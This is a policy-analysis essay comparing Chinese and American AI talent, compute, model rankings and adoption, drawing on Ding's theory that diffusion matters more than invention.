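
The AI Futures Project argues that extra researchers would do little to make up for scarce chips. It supposes that China gains two to four times as much research talent as the United States, then compares this with a model of AI systems joining the research staff. In that model, a thousandfold increase in staff, all as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times because they run short of compute to test their ideas. The project concludes that China's advantage "barely even registers" on this scale.

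That is too dismissive, even on the project's own numbers. If the benefit of extra researchers follows a simple power law through that one result, two to four times the talent would make research about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which is a large gain. But China's present advantage is much smaller. By Carnegie's count, it has 1.2 researchers for every one in the United States, which on the same curve would make research less than 10% faster.

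In *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony supporting tighter controls, Feith (2026) also calls compute the likely deciding factor and points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named chips as their main constraint. These leaders may have reasons to stress the shortage, but they have at least as much reason to sound confident to customers and investors. At the January 2026 conference in Beijing where Lin spoke, researchers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist (not the researcher of the same name who left Anthropic for Google), was more hopeful, but thought China would need better chipmaking and more willingness to take risks in research.

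Scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient, but American companies can use most of the same techniques on many more chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Chinese companies have, for instance, used separate groups of chips to process a user's request and to generate the answer. Huawei has designed a chip for the first stage, with slower but more plentiful memory. Scarcity can also slow development directly. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

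Another reply is that the controls will become less effective as Chinese chips improve. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western chip was about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as powerful in 2025. They also quote Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said China was "right behind us". Huang was talking about hardware rather than researchers, and he had a commercial interest because Nvidia wanted to resume sales to China. He had warned Trump that the company stood to lose $5.5 billion.

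The trend has since reversed. Epoch's newer comparison, which uses a different type of arithmetic, puts the gap at nearly sevenfold in 2026 and projects about 17-fold in 2027. The argument looks stronger for the 2030s. Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Huawei plans to start stacking its processors' circuits in layers in 2030 to make up for lacking the best chipmaking machines. Even the AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak.

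### The gap so far

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap looks nearly closed on another widely quoted measure, Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The lead had been more than 300 points in May 2023.

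The 2.7% figure means little by itself, because the zero point of the Arena scale is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. According to Epoch, voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini about as often. Those two models are about six points apart on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, two of the strongest models of late 2025, were about nine points apart. So a gap that looks small in votes can amount to several months of progress on harder tests. Many Arena users ask questions that either model can answer well, and their votes also reflect style.

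Both measures also leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, said in January 2026 that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many of their models private while Chinese companies publish most of their best work. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese one releases its model at once, a measured lag of seven months is really ten. Rivals also can't distil a model they have no access to.

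American models still lead in more recent rankings. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's model third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). In early December the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

Epoch thinks the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. The rise in China's share of top-tier researchers since 2022 has had no obvious effect on the lag. The extra researchers may have made little difference, or they may have kept China from falling further behind as the controls tightened. The index doesn't show which.

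### Students and automated research

It may also be too soon to see the effect of China's larger research workforce, since so many of its researchers are still students. If so, today's models reflect the smaller workforce of several years ago.

But AI now does part of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that research goes a quarter faster. Still, a company that can hand research to AI can expand its research capacity by buying chips, and the United States has far more chips than China.

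The AI Futures Project applies this argument directly to China when it compares talent with compute. Epoch AI applies it too, warning that companies with more compute could use their best models to speed up their own research, which would widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute did not grow. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Anthropic's figures suggest that the effect has grown since.

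Chinese laboratories can automate research too, with models some months behind, but they have fewer spare chips to run them on. Good human judgement might become more valuable for a while, since someone has to choose which of the many AI-generated ideas deserve scarce compute. This is an inference, but if it is right, a few excellent researchers would be more useful than a large number of good ones.

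Much therefore depends on when automated research takes off. The AI Futures Project expects this in 2027 or 2028, before most of China's current students are senior researchers and before its chip industry can catch up. If it happens only in the 2030s, the project agrees that China will be in a strong position.

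## Whether leading research leads to wide use of AI

A country whose best models are several months behind its rival's can still gain more from AI if more of its firms, hospitals and public offices use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that wide use matters more than invention in the long run, and that counts of papers and scientists are a poor guide to how widely a country uses AI. In 2024 he expected the United States to use AI more widely than China. Some of his evidence is now dated, and people who expect China to lead in use now make similar arguments.

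### Why use might matter more than invention

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is about general-purpose technologies like electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most of the economy and combine well with other inventions. Ding thinks a country gains more when businesses far from the new industry adopt the technology, which can take decades, than it does from the new industry's own profits. An older school of thought holds that a country pulls ahead by dominating the new industry and collecting those profits.

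*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) separates a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity for diffusion, the spread of inventions into ordinary use. A country that invents well but adopts slowly has a "diffusion deficit". Diffusion requires adapting inventions to particular uses, such as fitting an electric motor to one kind of loom or a language model to one insurer's claims forms. Ordinary engineers do most of this work, and the inventor rarely does. Ding therefore looks at how many competent engineers a country trains and how easily knowledge passes between its universities and its firms.

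By this distinction, a count of NeurIPS authors measures innovation. The Carnegie Endowment study links talent to AI models and treats applications as a separate layer.

### German chemistry and American machines

Before the First World War, Germany had the world's best chemists. Germans won five of the first fourteen Nobel prizes in chemistry, and the only American winner came in 1914, the last of those years. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Anyone who forecast economic leadership based on where the elite scientists were would have picked Germany.

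American manufacturers were strong in machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Tools that are precise enough make interchangeable parts, so a factory can assemble a product without a craftsman filing each piece to fit. A milling machine that makes parts for guns can also make them for sewing machines or bicycles, so improvements in one industry were useful in others. American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and professional associations agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. Other countries built more sophisticated machinery, but American factories used more machines. By 1907 they had more than twice as much installed horsepower per worker as factories in Germany or Britain.

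Even in chemistry, Ding argues, the United States gained more by applying basic processes across many industries than Germany did from its discoveries.

The economic record fits this account only loosely. By Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person was already a third higher in the United States than in Germany in 1870, and about 45% higher in 1913. Over that period, income per person grew by 117% in the United States, 98% in Germany and 54% in Britain. Germany nearly kept pace with the United States and grew much faster than Britain, so its lead in chemistry doesn't seem to have hurt its growth. The United States also had plentiful land and minerals and a huge home market, so it's hard to say how much of its lead came from its engineers.

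Ding's Soviet example is closer to the present question because American officials then worried about the number of Soviet scientists. The Soviet Union was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country. In one comparison of countries across nine technologies, it ranked best at pioneering them and worst at adopting them. Its productivity growth was slowing by the 1970s. The parallel with China may be limited, though, because Soviet factories worked to a plan and had little reason to adopt new methods, whereas Chinese firms compete fiercely with one another.

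The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly accept Ding's history but doubt that it helps with prediction. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding offers no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, and that a lag of decades makes the theory hard to act on. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen would like Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread a technology well, so that good institutions are not inferred from good results. Their objection matters for China because the answer there depends heavily on which indicators one chooses.

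### China's diffusion deficit, as of 2024

Ding's article sorts the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China's average rank in the world was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators.

Ding gives more evidence in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024). China ranked 83rd and the United States 16th on an index of access to and use of information technology from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Ding gives no year for these ranks, and the agency published no edition of the index between 2017 and 2023, so they may be old. He also finds that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, and that universities and companies exchanged too little technical knowledge.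 He treats high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions.

For AI, Ding counts the universities that can train an average AI engineer. A university qualifies if it employs at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones qualified.

Ding's test is a low bar, which makes China's count of 29 universities more striking. Peterson (2023) told a US congressional commission that China's Ministry of Education was working to standardise an AI major across 440 universities. If only 29 of those had a researcher who met the test, more than nine in ten were teaching AI without one.

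This test is Ding's most direct evidence on AI, but it is also the evidence most likely to be out of date. It relies on conference papers, so China's result must have improved as its researchers published more. The number of NeurIPS authors working in China roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and the additional authors are unlikely to have all joined the same 29 universities. A new count might still favour the United States, but probably by much less.

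In the book, Ding concludes that, "at present", the United States is "better positioned to develop the ...". He goes further in his September 2024 essay, advising the United States to worry much less about China overtaking it in foundational technologies and more about the risks from a China facing a long economic slowdown. Both came out before DeepSeek released R1 and before Beijing made the use of AI a national programme.

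### Who uses AI more now

The change is clearest in robots. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to Fortune's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Its many factories help explain that total, but China also has more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in China in 2023, and 295 in the United States.

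The evidence on AI software is much more mixed. SAS, an American software company, surveyed 1,600 managers worldwide in 2024 and found that more organisations used generative AI in China than in the United States. But 24% of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese ones. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) estimates that a much larger share of working-age people use AI in the United States than in China.

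| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities that pass Ding's test | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023 | 470 | 295 |
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS) | 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | Second half of 2025 | about 16% | about 28% |

Neither of the last two rows is very reliable. SAS surveyed managers who already worked with data or AI, and their organisations are not typical. About a quarter of all US businesses used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The SAS figure for American organisations in 2024 is more than double that, most likely because the Census Bureau includes small firms. A Chinese figure from a survey of large organisations therefore can't be compared with the Census figure.

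Microsoft's estimate has the opposite problem. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for use that those data don't cover, which must be substantial in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps on their phones. Its estimate implies roughly 160 million Chinese users. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. The official count may include people who have tried a chatbot once or twice, and it doesn't cover firms. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of three, it is hard to tell which country's people use AI more, and the data on firms are no better.

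The case that China is well placed to lead in use therefore rests more on its priorities than on measured adoption. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu make this case in *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America* (*The New York Times*, 2025), warning that American companies are preoccupied with building superhuman AI while China concentrates on using existing AI. In 2020 Schmidt co-wrote an article on whether China was beating the United States to "AI supremacy", and Drezner names him among those whose view Ding's book contradicts. By 2025 Schmidt agreed with Ding that use is important, but he drew the opposite conclusion about China.

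David Kang, another of the reviewers, thinks China is likely to catch up with the United States, though Japan never was. One reason to take this seriously is China's size. Japan has had around half of America's population or less since the 1980s, so it would have needed about twice the American income per person to match the US economy, while China needs only about a quarter of American income per person. Similarly, China could have the larger AI-using economy even if its typical firm used AI much less than a typical American firm.

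The chip shortage that limits Chinese laboratories could also slow adoption, though a small model that does one job in a factory needs far less compute than a frontier model.

### Americans using Chinese models

Technology also spreads across borders, so the country that trains the researchers may not be the one that benefits most from their work. Ding cites an estimate that over 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

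American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, now use Chinese open-weight AI models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the job. The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this on November 20, 2026, which The Record covers in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

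The report is good evidence that Chinese researchers make models people want to use, but much weaker evidence that China leads in use, since the users here are American. If cheap Chinese models help American firms adopt AI sooner, China's talent is adding to an American lead in use. A broad ban would protect against the risks the chairs describe, but it would also raise AI costs for firms that had to switch. China would still gain some influence when developers abroad build on its models, and its companies may later sell those developers other services.

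### What Chinese talent policy is for

The Chinese government wants talent both to do frontier research and to put AI to use. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called building a corps of high-end talent the "priority of priorities" (重中之重). It also asked for AI courses in primary and secondary schools.

The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, puts more weight on use. It aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but does not explain how to measure this. It also calls for AI teaching at every stage of education. The plan still includes frontier research, and tells institutions to give young researchers more room to explore AI's "no-man's land" (无人区).

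By Ding's standard, mass training is the more important half of this policy, but the quality of that training is its weak point. Since September 2025, Beijing's schools have had to give pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. These lessons may make people more willing to use AI, but they won't produce engineers. The AI majors could produce engineers if their universities have people who can teach the subject.

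Recruiting top scientists helps leading research more than it helps the wide use of AI. Since 2006, China has run programmes to bring its scientists home, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Reuters reported in 2023 that a newer programme, Qiming, offered recruits signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. In October 2025, China added the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without an employer's invitation.

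The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) report that these offers have attracted few foreigners so far. Both rely on Carnegie's ratio of 30 to 1, which leaves out the Indians, Europeans and others China might recruit.

A better test is the share of researchers in China who took their first degree abroad. Carnegie's figures imply that about 3% did (between 1% and 5%, allowing for rounding), compared with about two-thirds of researchers in the United States. Simon (2026) uses the term "capture effect" for America's ability to attract foreign students and keep them through their best years, and China has no comparable ability.

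The K visa began only weeks before the 2025 conference, so these figures are too early to show its effect. IANS says they are also too early to show the effect of recent American visa limits and research funding cuts, since most of the researchers in the sample chose where to study or work years earlier.

China also tries to keep its AI talent. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such limits may protect secrets and prevent some departures. But under Ding's theory, they also make it harder for China to absorb foreign methods, because much of what engineers know is never published and is hard to learn without contact with the people who use those methods.

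China's failure to attract foreigners probably matters little for how widely it uses AI, because it has plenty of its own graduates and no country recruits millions of ordinary engineers from abroad. That failure matters more for building frontier models if a few exceptional people produce most of the advances and many of them come from neither China nor the United States.

### One pool of talent, several forecasts

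In 2020 Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. A frontier laboratory can employ only a tiny fraction of these graduates, and in China a shortage of chips is likely to limit it before a shortage of applicants does. The rest of the economy can employ far more of them, so extra graduates should do more for China's use of AI than for its best models.

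Per resident, however, China awarded about a fifth fewer of these degrees than the United States, because its population is more than four times as large. This difference matters if the forecast is about how thoroughly the average firm will use AI, but much less if it is about the total size of the AI-using economy.

AI may also reduce the need for engineers. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and might drive its own spread. If a model can write the software that connects it to an insurer's claims system, a country with few engineers can adopt AI almost as fast as one with many. Ding's 159 universities and China's 440 would then matter less.

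Even if chips decide which country has the best models, Carnegie's talent count could still support a prediction that China will lead in using AI, because many of the researchers counted teach the engineers who will put it to work. But if most Chinese engineers train at universities that those researchers never join, Ding could accept the same count without predicting that China will lead in either models or use.
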